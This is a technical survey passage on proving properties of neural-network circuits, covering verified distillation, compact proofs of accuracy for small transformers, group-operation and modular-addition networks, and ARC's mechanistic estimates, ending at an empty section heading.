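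Both tasks involve finding an opening mark and copying its type. Somani therefore attributes the difference in circuit size to how this model distributes the computation, not to the difficulty of the tasks.

Somani then took the 1,280 prompts of the last round, half with single quotes and half with double quotes, as the domain and tried to construct a circuit that was exact on all of them, rather than look for one that would pass a fresh test. The selected quote circuit contained two attention heads, 7.11 and 9.0. A search found short programs to replace their attention patterns.

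Retraining the whole model failed again. Two runs of 10,000 steps did not reach exact agreement. A corrected version did, but removing both program heads changed none of its answers, so it did not depend on them. Somani then removed the same two heads from the model as it was before the programs were installed, and it still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly. The model already had a backup route, and retraining had only extended it to the other 24 prompts.

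The solution, which Somani calls verified distillation, was to freeze every weight outside the program heads and train only the heads' value and output matrices. These matrices have no effect when the heads are removed, so without the heads the model behaves exactly as it did before training. Training therefore cannot create a new bypass, though the old one remains. The method made both the full model and the circuit correct on all 1,280 prompts, and tuning only one scaling factor per head was enough. The model's perplexity on web text rose from 24.67 to 25.57.

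Head 9.0 turned out to be unnecessary, which left a chain with three edges:

embedding → first MLP → program head 7.11 → logits.

This circuit passed all four checks on the whole domain in 66.6 seconds. Its smallest certified radius was 0.0151, above the required 0.01. For a given prompt, the program's choice of positions is known and the sign of every LeakyReLU input can be computed, so the whole circuit reduces to arithmetic with exact fractions and the solver has nothing left to search. An earlier encoding that kept all the intermediate variables took about 494 seconds to build for one prompt.

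### How strong the GPT-2-scale result is

The equivalence proof amounts to running the circuit on 1,280 prompts in exact arithmetic. Proving robustness then takes one division per prompt. In a chain, every edge is almost automatically necessary, since cutting any of them stops information about the quotation mark from reaching the output. With an edge cut, the circuit should give the same answer to every prompt and be wrong on half of them, which fits Somani's finding that cutting each edge changed exactly 640 answers.

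Somani states that the verified object was constructed and is not a mechanism of the original model. An installed program determines which position the head attends to, and the trained weights only have to carry the type of mark from that position to the output. The result lies between verifying a circuit that training produced and verifying networks like those of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, whose weights a language model wrote from scratch. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a language model that modified networks using only their weights and a description of the task. The model passed every test on constructed weights. Its failures were concentrated in groups of tests that used weights learned from data, where it passed 69%.

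On this domain, the circuit and the full rebuilt model always choose the same quotation mark, so the circuit is faithful in that sense. But comparing their outputs cannot show that the model hardly depends on the circuit. When the program heads are removed, the backup route still gives the right answer on 98% of the prompts.

The result also covers only the 1,280 prompts. A solver found a counterexample among synthetic inputs of at most three tokens, and the final circuit had no fresh test. Given how the earlier circuits failed, more errors on other inputs would not be surprising. Somani has not verified a bracket circuit at this scale.

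### Checking a program against a surrogate

Somani's other method leaves the circuit unchanged. It records the circuit's outputs on a finite set of abstract inputs and trains a small ReLU network, the surrogate, to reproduce them. A search then generates a candidate program built from parts such as counters and switches, and a solver looks for an input on which the program and the surrogate disagree. If the surrogate matches both the circuit and the program on the whole finite domain, the program also matches the circuit there.

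Somani tried this on quote and bracket circuits from weight-sparse transformers, in which training forces most weights to zero. Both proposed programs matched all the examples used to select them. The solver confirmed the bracket program on the whole abstract domain but refuted the quote program with a three-token input, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks. On this input, the program output a double quotation mark, while the circuit and the surrogate output a single quotation mark.

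The refutation shows that the program does not describe what the circuit does. It also seems to expose an error in the circuit, because the program's answer looks right for the task, but a program written to define correct behaviour could have passed the same input. This method is useful for testing explanations of a circuit that one does not want to modify, but the solver's proof is about the surrogate.

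### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Sparse training can simplify circuits without rebuilding them afterwards. In the sparsest models of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. At the same loss on a set of Python tasks, their circuits are about 16 times smaller than those of comparable dense models. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. Single weights may also be meaningful. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so this approach is unlikely to scale to the largest models.

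A circuit this small can show why a specification would fail. One such circuit decides whether a list in Python code is nested and so needs two closing brackets. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole text, and a later head applies a threshold to the average. A nested list with two open brackets in 40 tokens gives an average of 0.05, while a flat list with one in 10 tokens gives 0.1. Because the nested list has the lower average, no threshold can classify both correctly, so this mechanism cannot be right for lists of every length. In experiments, the full model failed on long nested lists, as predicted, and so did dense models of similar ability. The sparse model also failed when a comment before a flat list contained an unmatched bracket. A proof would need a domain that excludes such inputs.

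These circuits came from pruning and were tested on sampled prompts, without a proof that they were faithful. A replication on the forum LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, suggests that the lack of proof matters. It also found small, readable circuits, but pruning could find one even for the nonsense task of predicting "is" after a prompt with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. That circuit was more than 95% accurate with about 30 nodes. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

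The same replication pruned a model 100 times on prompts with one male and one female name, where the right pronoun refers to the first name. A circuit can succeed on these by using the first name's gender or the opposite of the second's. Of the 77 runs that reached the target loss, many produced circuits that failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on those prompts. A verifier that checked only the original prompts could still prove such a circuit correct. The replication removed nodes by setting them to zero, whereas the original work used averages, which its author thinks may give more faithful circuits.

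### Extracting a program from a trained network

In all these cases a person or a search proposed the program, but other methods try to extract it from the network itself. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, trained small recurrent networks, which process a list one item at a time and carry a hidden state from step to step. Their tool, MIPS, looks for hidden states that form clusters or a regular grid, translates them into bits or whole numbers, and searches for formulas that give the next state and the output. It produced correct Python programs for 32 of 62 tasks.

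When the network added binary numbers, its hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. Given carry b and the next two digits c and d, the extracted program outputs b ⊕ c ⊕ d and carries 1 if b + c + d > 1, as in school addition. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that this program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

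That proof covers the program, but the evidence that the network follows the program comes from samples. The exact methods for ReLU networks could in principle prove this too. One would have to find a small region around each cluster and prove that every pair of digits sends every state in that region to the correct next region. With four regions and four pairs of digits, this would take 16 queries. Checking the output in each region would take four more, and induction would then extend the proof to numbers of any length.

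In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) start by translating transformers exactly into their dialect of RASP, a programming language whose basic operations mirror those of a transformer. They prove that any GPT-2-style transformer whose layer normalisation can be replaced by a linear map has an equivalent program in this dialect, but the program's size grows exponentially with the model's. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, the translation has 16,201,616 lines.

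Pruning reduces this to three lines, but the result is no longer exact. Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program matches the model on at least 90% of random inputs. Where the models also worked on inputs longer than those in training, extraction succeeded for all eight algorithmic tasks and nine of 14 formal languages. It failed for all six tasks and languages where the models did not generalise in this way.

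*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) uses a language model to write Python programs that approximate the attention patterns of heads in existing language models. Replacing a quarter of the heads with such programs raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. In TinyLlama, however, replacing up to about a quarter of the heads was no better than deleting them. Somani's programs, by contrast, must give exactly the right answers on the declared domain, but their attention patterns may differ from the original head's.

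A transformer can also be designed so that its computation converts directly into Python. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) traces errors in programs extracted this way. One program correctly counts seven occurrences but gives a wrong answer because it has no label for seven.

### Learned circuits proved correct on every finite graph

The results with the broadest domains come from networks designed for extraction. In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) trained small circuits on questions about family trees and graphs, such as whether one vertex can be reached from another within six steps. Their proofs connect the trained weights to a formula, and that formula to the target, for graphs of any finite size.

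This is possible because every state is rounded to +1 or −1 after each step, which keeps numerical uncertainty from building up, and because each object receives only a summary of the others, such as whether a suitable neighbour exists, or a sum that stops growing at a fixed cap. The proof therefore has to cover only a finite number of cases, even though the number of possible graphs is unlimited. In one circuit, the output is between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for every person with no father in the data, and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for every person with one. A positive output means "yes", so the circuit computes "has a father" exactly.

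The remaining step is to prove that the extracted formula is equivalent to the target. For most tasks, the allowed formulas have a useful property: if two of them disagree on some graph, they also disagree on a small part of it, so checking small graphs is enough. For reachability within six steps, one learned circuit computes

Reach₄(x, y) or, for some z, Reach₂(x, z) and Reach₄(z, y),

where Reachₖ means reachable within k steps. The target formula takes the four-step part first, and the proof shows that the order makes no difference. Reach₂ and Reach₄ were themselves learned circuits with proofs of their own.

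Of 100 training runs on the ten main tasks, 74 produced a circuit with a complete proof, as did 22 of 40 runs on four auxiliary tasks. Another 12 circuits made no errors on validation or test data but could not be proved correct. At least two were wrong because they worked only if the graph contained a vertex that was not red, and no test graph had exposed this. At least one other was correct, but the checker could not handle its formula until someone simplified it. For six-step reachability, accuracy over all ten runs was 97.6%, but only two of the circuits were correct on every graph.

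Hara and Watanabe supplied the target formulas, the basic operations and the order in which circuits could reuse one another. Their method depends on the rounding and the simple summaries, so it does not transfer directly to a transformer.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) gives proofs for controllers that are also extracted from trained networks and that carry out algorithms step by step. The proofs match each state of the controller to a phase of the target algorithm, show that every step preserves the match, and use induction to cover runs of any length. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, generated the proofs. One result is that universal controllers extracted after training on five programs correctly simulate every binary Turing machine on every nonempty binary input. In one of the two extraction methods, the controller's graph of states is built from sampled runs. The graph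 stopped changing after 23 runs, which is evidence, but not proof, that it is complete.

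## Proving accuracy from a reverse-engineered algorithm

Hara and Watanabe could prove their circuits exactly right partly because the circuits round every state to +1 or −1. An ordinary transformer has no such rounding and usually makes a few mistakes, so a claim that it exactly matches a reference program would be false. It may still be possible to prove a lower bound on its accuracy, the fraction of inputs it gets right. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove such bounds using an account of how the model works. They call these proofs compact because checking one takes far fewer operations than running the model on every input.

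### A program and a theorem

A compact proof has two parts. The first is a program C that takes a model's weights W and returns a number. The second is a theorem, proved with pen and paper, that for every possible setting of the weights,

C(W) ≤ the accuracy of the model with weights W.

Running C on a model gives a number b, and the theorem guarantees that the model's accuracy is at least b. The theorem is short compared with the run of C, so Gross and colleagues measure proof length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

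A program that always returns 0 gives a true lower bound on any model's accuracy with almost no compute, while running the model on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes much more. In AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a podcast interview from March 2025, Gross explains that there is an easy compromise: running a perfect model on half of the inputs proves an accuracy of at least 50% with half the compute. An interpretation is useful for proofs if it gives a better trade-off between compute and the tightness of the bound.

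Suppose a researcher believes that one component of a model produces the answer and the rest is noise. For a group of inputs, C calculates the lead that the component gives the right answer, say 5 logits, and an upper bound on how much the rest of the model could reduce that lead. If the bound is 3, the model is right on the whole group. If the bound is 6, C counts the whole group as errors, even if the noise never gets that large.

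Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. It sets the unexplained parts of the model to worst-case values instead of zeros or averages. If the researcher has picked the wrong component, its lead will be small or the remainder will be large, and b may drop to 0. The bound is still true, because the theorem holds for all weights and does not assume the interpretation is right.

### A transformer that finds the largest number

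The main test case is Max-of-4, in which a model receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to return the largest, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. The model is a transformer with one layer, one attention head, vectors of length 32, and no MLP or normalisation. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these models from different random seeds. They trained each on less than 2.5% of the possible inputs, and the average accuracy over all inputs was 99.92%.

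The prediction comes from the last position. The logits there are the sum of two contributions, one from what the head copies to that position and one from the direct path, which takes the last token straight to the unembedding.

To see where the head attends, Gross and colleagues multiplied the embedding, query and key matrices into one 64 × 64 table of attention scores. The table is almost rank one, so each entry is nearly the product of one number for its row and one for its column. The row numbers, which correspond to the last token, are almost equal, so the score depends almost entirely on the token being attended to. The score rises by about 1.24 on average when that token increases by 1, so after softmax each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it.

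A second table, which combines the embedding, value, output and unembedding matrices, shows how attending to a token changes the logits. The diagonal entries are about 21.7 higher than the others on average, so the head raises the logit of whatever token it attends to. This pattern does not hold for tokens below about 7, but only one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of such tokens.

With these average values, the sequence 9, 12, 10, 11 gives 71% of the attention to 12 and 21% to 11, and the model easily gets the right answer. The sequence 11, 12, 11, 11 is much harder because the single 12 gets 53% of the attention and the three 11s together get 47%, so 12 leads by only about 1.5 logits. Entries in the direct path are about 2.5 in size, so here the "noise" could change the answer.

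### Reducing 17 million sequences to triples

The first shortcut uses a property of softmax. Take a sequence that ends in 20, has a maximum of 30, and also contains 7 and 12. For some wrong answer, let mᵢ be how much copying from position i favours 30 over that answer, let sᵢ be the attention score of position i, and let c be the direct path's contribution. The lead of 30 is then

c + (Σ exp(sᵢ) mᵢ) / (Σ exp(sᵢ)).

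Multiplying by the denominator, which is positive, does not change the sign. So 30 beats the wrong answer exactly when

Σ exp(sᵢ)(mᵢ + c) > 0.

If the order of the tokens makes no difference, this sum has one term for each token, T(7) + T(12) + T(30) + T(20). Replacing the 12 with a second 7 gives 2T(7) + T(30) + T(20), and replacing the 7 with a second 12 gives 2T(12) + T(30) + T(20). The original sum is the average of these two, so it is positive if both of them are. A model that is right on 7, 7, 30, 20 and on 12, 12, 30, 20 must therefore be right on 7, 12, 30, 20.

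Order makes a small difference in the real models, so Gross and colleagues prove a more complicated version. They assume the worst possible order and contribution from the position embeddings. Their program then has to check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the maximum, the last number and one other. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 such triples, each with a few ways to repeat the third number.

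This method takes about 2²⁵ operations, compared with 2⁴⁷ for running the model on every input, and proves an average accuracy of 95.3%. According to Gross, the only insight it requires is that the model gets its answer by attending to a single token.

The savings grow quickly with the length of the list. When the task is to find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, far more than any computer could perform. The program that checks triples needs about 2²⁹ and proves an average accuracy of 88.4%. For lists of five and ten numbers, the proven averages are 94.1% and 91.4%.

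### Cheaper proofs and looser bounds

Gross describes starting from a compute budget, such as one that grows with the square of the vocabulary size, and then looking for a proof that fits. With that budget, C cannot loop over all triples. It can save time by treating all numbers well below the maximum alike, since they get little attention. For a chosen gap, C assigns every number at least that far below the maximum the worst copying behaviour found among such numbers, and checks whether the model would still output the maximum.

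The proof counts sequences with another number inside the gap as errors, which can substantially lower the accuracy it establishes. If every number other than the maximum had to be at least 7 smaller, only (58/64)⁴ ≈ 67% of the sequences would qualify.

Bounding a sum f(x, y) + g(y, z) without looping over all three variables is also difficult. Minimising the two terms separately is quick, but it allows y to take different values in each. Suppose y is 0 or 1, f is 10y, and g is −10y + z, with z between −0.1 and 0.1. The sum is z, so its minimum is −0.1. The separate minima are 0 and −10.1, which give a bound of −10.1.

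The "mean+diff" trick averages g over z, which gives −10y here, and moves this average into the first term. The first term becomes 0 and the second becomes z, so the bound is −0.1, which is exact. The trick works well when g varies a lot with y and only a little with z. Several parts of the Max-of-4 models behave like this.

In the third step, C avoids multiplying out the full attention table by keeping only its rank-one part and bounding the remainder. A standard bound based on singular values is too loose because it counts changes that shift all the scores in a row equally, which do not affect the softmax output. Bounding only the differences within a row is much tighter. The same method applies to the direct path, where only differences between logits matter.

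Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies in all. These are averages over the 151 models:

| Strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check triples | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Group small numbers, with mean+diff | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Group small numbers, without mean+diff | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Rank-one attention, row differences | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Rank-one attention, standard bound | 2²² | 28.4% |
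| Low-rank direct path, row differences | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| Low-rank direct path, standard bound | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The rank-one step saves no computation at this size, but it makes the computation needed to handle the attention table grow more slowly with the vocabulary.

The shorter proofs also leave less of the model unexplained. Brute force treats the model as a lookup table with 64 logits for each of 64⁴ inputs, which leaves 2³⁰ numbers unexplained. By a similar count, checking triples leaves about 2¹⁴, and the strategies that use less compute leave about 2¹² or 2¹³.

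Gross and colleagues compared the 151 models to test whether a more faithful interpretation gives a tighter bound. The attention table is closer to rank one in some models than in others. A good measure of this is the ratio of the table's largest singular value to its second largest, which averages about 620. Among proofs of the same length that use the rank-one approximation, models with higher ratios tended to get tighter bounds. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the fitted line rises from a bound of 54% of the true accuracy at a ratio of 500 to 60% at a ratio of 800.

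The ratio accounts for 41% of the variation between models in that case, and for 22% to 42% with longer lists or a larger vocabulary. This is moderate evidence about one component of one kind of model. Across all the strategies combined, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have looser bounds. This is because people use the extra understanding to make proofs much shorter, which usually reduces accuracy.

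### Multiplying permutations

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi et al., 2024) uses compact proofs to compare rival explanations of the same networks. Most of its results concern S₅, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. Each network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. It takes two rearrangements, x and y, and must return xy, the result of applying y and then x. There are 14,400 possible input pairs.

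Two research teams had already proposed incompatible explanations of how such networks work. Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that the network represents x and y as matrices and multiplies them. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that its neurons detect whether the product belongs to certain subsets built from cosets, which are shifted copies of a subgroup.

Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed. In its simplest form for S₅, the circuit assigns a number α to each of the five positions and has one neuron for each pair of positions (i, j). The input to that neuron is

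α(x⁻¹(i)) − α(y(j)),

where y(j) is the position to which y moves j, and x⁻¹(i) is the position that x moves to i. If xy moves j to i, these two positions are the same, so the input is 0 and the neuron is inactive. Whenever the neuron is active, it lowers the logit of every answer that moves j to i, relative to the other answers.

So no active neuron can lower the right answer's logit in this way. Five neurons can lower the logit of a wrong answer z, one for each pair (z(j), j). Their inputs sum to zero, because each α appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the five numbers are all different, the inputs cannot all be zero, so at least one is positive and z ends up with a lower logit than the right answer. Trained networks combine several circuits of this general type.

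The explanation also shows why networks learn this circuit much more often than a related one that uses vectors of the same dimension, a puzzle from the 2023 work. The smallest complete version of the related circuit needs 100 neurons, while this one needs 25.

To turn the explanation into a proof, Wu and colleagues label each neuron with its role. The program then proceeds in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the labels exactly.
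2. Calculate by how much the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. For each pair of inputs, bound how far the real network's logits could reduce that lead.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

In the circuit above, the right answer leads its closest rival by the same amount for every pair x and y, so step 2 needs only one run of the idealised network. If the labels were wrong, the idealised network would not resemble the real one, and the bound would be weak but still valid.

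The program proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 trained networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running all the pairs. This saving is small, but it increases for larger groups because the program's running time grows with the square of the group's size instead of its cube.

Most of the bounds were near 100% or at 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not fit the explanation. In some, α varied from neuron to neuron, and others lacked the neurons for some pairs. The average bound was 50.4% for all 100 networks and 91.7% for the 55 without either defect.

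The earlier explanations gave no useful bounds. A program based on cosets gave an accuracy bound of 0% for every network, because the possible difference between the idealised and real networks was much larger than the lead. The matrix explanation treats the ReLU step as a black box, so it does not explain how the network gets from its inputs to the product.

### Modular addition as numerical integration

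*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examines a ReLU layer that earlier research had treated as a black box. The layer is part of a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. The transformer's attention weights are fixed, so the 512-neuron ReLU layer is the only nonlinear step. Researchers already knew that the network represents the inputs a and b as points on circles and that the ReLU layer doubles an angle, but they had shown this only by running the layer on every input.

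Yip and colleagues found that each neuron works mainly at one frequency k, a multiple of 2π/59. It also has a phase φ that shifts its input, and the phase of its effect on the output is almost exactly 2φ. In a layer with infinitely many such neurons, adding up their contributions to the logit of answer c would amount to calculating an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π.

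The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum, but a single frequency does not separate the answers well. At the frequency 12 times 2π/59, the cosine is 1 for the right answer and 0.994 for an answer off by 5. The main model uses the multiples 12, 18, 21 and 22. If all four counted equally, their cosines would add up to 4 for the right answer and only 0.85 for the one off by 5.

With finitely many neurons, the layer approximates the integral by a sum of rectangles. Neuron i supplies a rectangle whose height is the value of the curve at φᵢ and whose width comes from the weights. To bound the error, Yip and colleagues split ReLU(t) into t/2 + |t|/2. The first half is linear and easy to handle directly. For the second half, the slope of the curve is never more than 2, so at any point φ the rectangle and the curve differ by at most 2|φ − φᵢ|. The total error is therefore at most

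2 Σᵢ ∫ |φ − φᵢ| dφ,

where each integral covers the width of one rectangle. A second sum covers neurons whose output phase is not exactly 2φᵢ. Neither sum involves a, b or c, so one pass over the neurons bounds the error for all inputs at once. Relative to the average size of the integral, the results were:

| Frequency (× 2π/59) | Actual error | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
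| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

Yip and colleagues count any bound below 1 as meaningful, since a layer that output nothing would have an error of 1. Their bounds are about ten to sixteen times the actual errors. They apply to the integral, not the model's accuracy, and are too loose to show that the right answer has the highest logit. They are loose because nobody has found a quick way to prove that the errors from overlaps and gaps between the rectangles largely cancel.

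The formula also leaves out part of the layer's behaviour. The contribution at each frequency has an extra factor of |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, which is close to zero for some pairs of inputs and should make the model unreliable on them. Most neurons also have a weaker second frequency, twice the first, which adds to the right answer's lead for exactly those pairs.

Of 151 models trained from different seeds, 100 had neurons whose input and output frequencies all matched. These models used 358 frequencies in total. For 82% of the frequencies, the measured errors were all below 0.1, and the median proved bound was 47% of the trivial one.

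### Generating the proofs automatically

In each of these projects, people had to work out the explanation and write the program by hand. Gross told AXRP that the methods for bounding errors in Max-of-4 did work exactly the same way for groups and modular addition. But a language model does so many things that writing a separate explanation for each is hardly practical.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes getting the explanation from a crosscoder, a network trained to reconstruct a model's activations in many layers at once from a single list of features. Only a few features are active at a time. In outline, the proof takes the crosscoder's reconstruction as the idealised model and bounds its distance from the real activations layer by layer. Errors accumulate as in Andric's theorem about copied transformer blocks, and each layer adds new error, partly because features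 interact. A proof is short if it can treat each feature separately, but a ReLU neuron that receives two features at once may respond differently from the sum of its responses to each. The simplest version keeps the feature with the largest effect on each neuron and treats the others as error.

For TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, the largest feature accounted for an average of 30% of a neuron's total input from features. Adding a penalty during the crosscoder's training raised this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. With one of the penalised crosscoders, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron in one layer retained 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for a standard crosscoder. These results are measured, not proved. The proof gives meaningful bounds within a single MLP layer, but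 its bounds for the full network are still vacuous.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses neural network verifiers to bound the gap between individual layers of GPT-2 and the more interpretable networks that researchers substitute for them, over a region around a given sentence. The bound guarantees how closely a substitute matches a single layer, not whether the model's output is correct.

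### Tightness as a measure of understanding

Gross first wanted proofs for their own sake, but later saw them mainly as a way to grade interpretations. The grade combines the length of the proof with the tightness of its bound. Gross mainly argues that simpler measures are easy to game. Causal scrubbing, for example, replaces the activations that an explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the model still behaves the same. An explanation that consists of the whole network passes this test perfectly. If a model always returns the largest number, "it computes the maximum" is a short and accurate description, but it doesn't explain how the model does it.

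Neither of these would do well as a compact proof. The first is as long as brute force, and the second does not help anyone write a program that derives the claim from the weights. Gross thinks this would make proofs a good target for AI systems that interpret other models, because people could grade the result without trusting the system.

Attempts to write proofs have also exposed gaps in understanding. Gross says that whenever a proof could not be made shorter, the cause was something about the model that was still unclear, such as how the rectangles in modular addition cancel. The 0% bounds for groups led Wu and colleagues to networks that did not fit their explanation. Causal experiments were less revealing. When Wu and colleagues took a network where the coset explanation cannot be true and repeated the experiments that had supported it, the results again favored that explanation.

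A loose bound is harder to interpret than a tight one. Wu and colleagues regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but they do not regard a vacuous bound as strong evidence against one, because there is no formal rule for translating an explanation into a program. They acknowledge that their program for cosets may have been more pessimistic than necessary, and that the coset explanation includes correct observations. On Max-of-4, the mean+diff trick doubled the bound from 35% to 70% for the same models with about the same amount of computation. The trick exploits a fact about those models, but the improvement also reflects a better choice of inequality, so a low bound may mean only that nobody has found the right inequality yet.

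In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw on the philosophy of science to list properties that make one explanation better than another, including accuracy, simplicity and the ability to connect separate observations. They assess four interpretability methods against these properties and find compact proofs promising because these proofs take many of them into account. Jaburi is also an author of the work on groups, so this is not an independent endorsement.

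The more basic problem is how much of each proof deals with error terms, which Gross put at "essentially all of it". In the group networks, checking the idealised model takes one run, and nearly all the remaining work goes into bounding how far the real network departs from it. Gross distinguishes explaining how an algorithm gets the right answer from explaining how a particular set of weights comes to carry it out. Someone could understand the algorithm completely and still get a bound of 0%. Gross says current interpretability research looks "horrible" when judged by proofs alone, but thinks it is doing well at discovering how networks can perform a task at all.

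## Approximation error, proof length and estimates without proof

The error terms that take up most of a compact proof also make its bound looser as models grow. The proof uses a worst-case bound for every part of the model that nobody has explained, and when several such parts feed into one another, their worst-case bounds multiply.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a layer has 100 inputs and 100 outputs, and each output is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by 0.1 or −0.1 with signs chosen at random. If every input is off by 0.01 in one direction or the other, then in the worst case all the errors push an output the same way, and it is off by 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1. If the signs of the errors are unrelated to the weights, most of the errors cancel and the output is typically off by √100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01.

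Stacking four of these layers and bounding each in turn gives:

| After layer | Typical error | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 100 |

If the inputs are about 1 in size, so are the outputs, and a bound of 100 is useless. Multiplying the four matrices together first gives a single matrix whose entries average about 0.08 in size, so the largest possible error is about 0.08. Nearly all of the bound of 100 comes from assuming that the worst case in one layer can coincide with the worst case in the next. But multiplying the matrices takes three million multiplications, compared with 40,000 for the layer-by-layer bound, and the layers can't be combined into a single matrix if there are ReLUs between them.

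A proof about the transformers that find the largest of four numbers would be shorter if it approximated each of the matrices behind their attention table separately, without multiplying them out. When Gross and colleagues tried this, their bound on the table's error was also too loose. It was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting accuracy bound was trivial. These models have only one layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short, understandable reason why noise doesn't build up from layer to layer.

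### Presuming a lack of structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this work, drew a stronger conclusion from it. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof that errors cancel has to rule out any hidden pattern that makes them add up, and the absence of a pattern is hard to prove. One of ARC's examples is the decimal expansion of π. About a tenth of the digits should be zeros, because nothing seems to favour one digit over another, but ARC describes proofs of such statements as out of reach.

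Circuits raise the same difficulty. In one image network, a neuron that detects curves feeds a later curve detector. To guarantee how the later neuron behaves, one would have to prove that no other neuron cancels the first one's signal. Researchers normally assume this unless someone has found such a neuron.

ARC proposes to reason this way openly, by assuming there is no structure except what someone has pointed out and making the best guess on that basis. The guess is 1/10 for the fraction of π's digits that are zero, and an error of about 0.01 for the four layers above. These guesses can be revised if someone finds more structure.

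ARC now calls a number, such as a model's accuracy, a mechanistic estimate if one deduces it from the weights instead of inferring it from sampled runs. *ARC progress update*, a post from 2025, explains the difference with an estimator that runs a model on a hundred inputs and gets the same answer each time. Suppose that answer is "yes", there are 1,024 possible inputs, and the model's structure suggests that half of all answers should be "yes". A sampling method would estimate that 100% of the answers are "yes". A mechanistic method would count the hundred known answers and assume that half of the other 924 are "yes", giving 55%. A higher mechanistic estimate would need to be justified by the model's structure.

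ARC estimated the accuracy of one of the largest-of-four models by roughly following the proof based on triples, but approximating the error terms instead of bounding them. The estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

### Two ways to grade an estimate

Compact proofs have two grades, length and tightness. Surprise accounting, ARC's counterpart, measures both in bits:

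total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on. The second measures how unlikely the model's behaviour still is given the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight bits and outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output has one bit of surprise, the same as a coin landing heads. It takes one bit to specify that the last gate is an OR. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so this explanation reduces the surprise of each output to log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits.

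| What the explanation includes | Explanation | Remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The patterns show that the bottom half of the circuit computes the negation of the top half. On every input, one of the two halves outputs TRUE, so the OR is always TRUE. In this case, the best explanation of the circuit's output is also a proof.

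For a trained model, ARC compares the total with the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. If the total is no larger, ARC considers the model fully understood.

The other test compares an estimate with random sampling. For a model with accuracy p, estimating the accuracy from N random inputs gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/N. A mechanistic estimate passes if its squared error is no larger for the same amount of computation. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every architecture has a mechanistic estimator that can pass this test, given suitable advice about the particular model's structure.

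Using structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025), another version of the same post, describes a failure that occurs only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The failure has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so seeing it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes only about three million runs.

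### What is lost without proof

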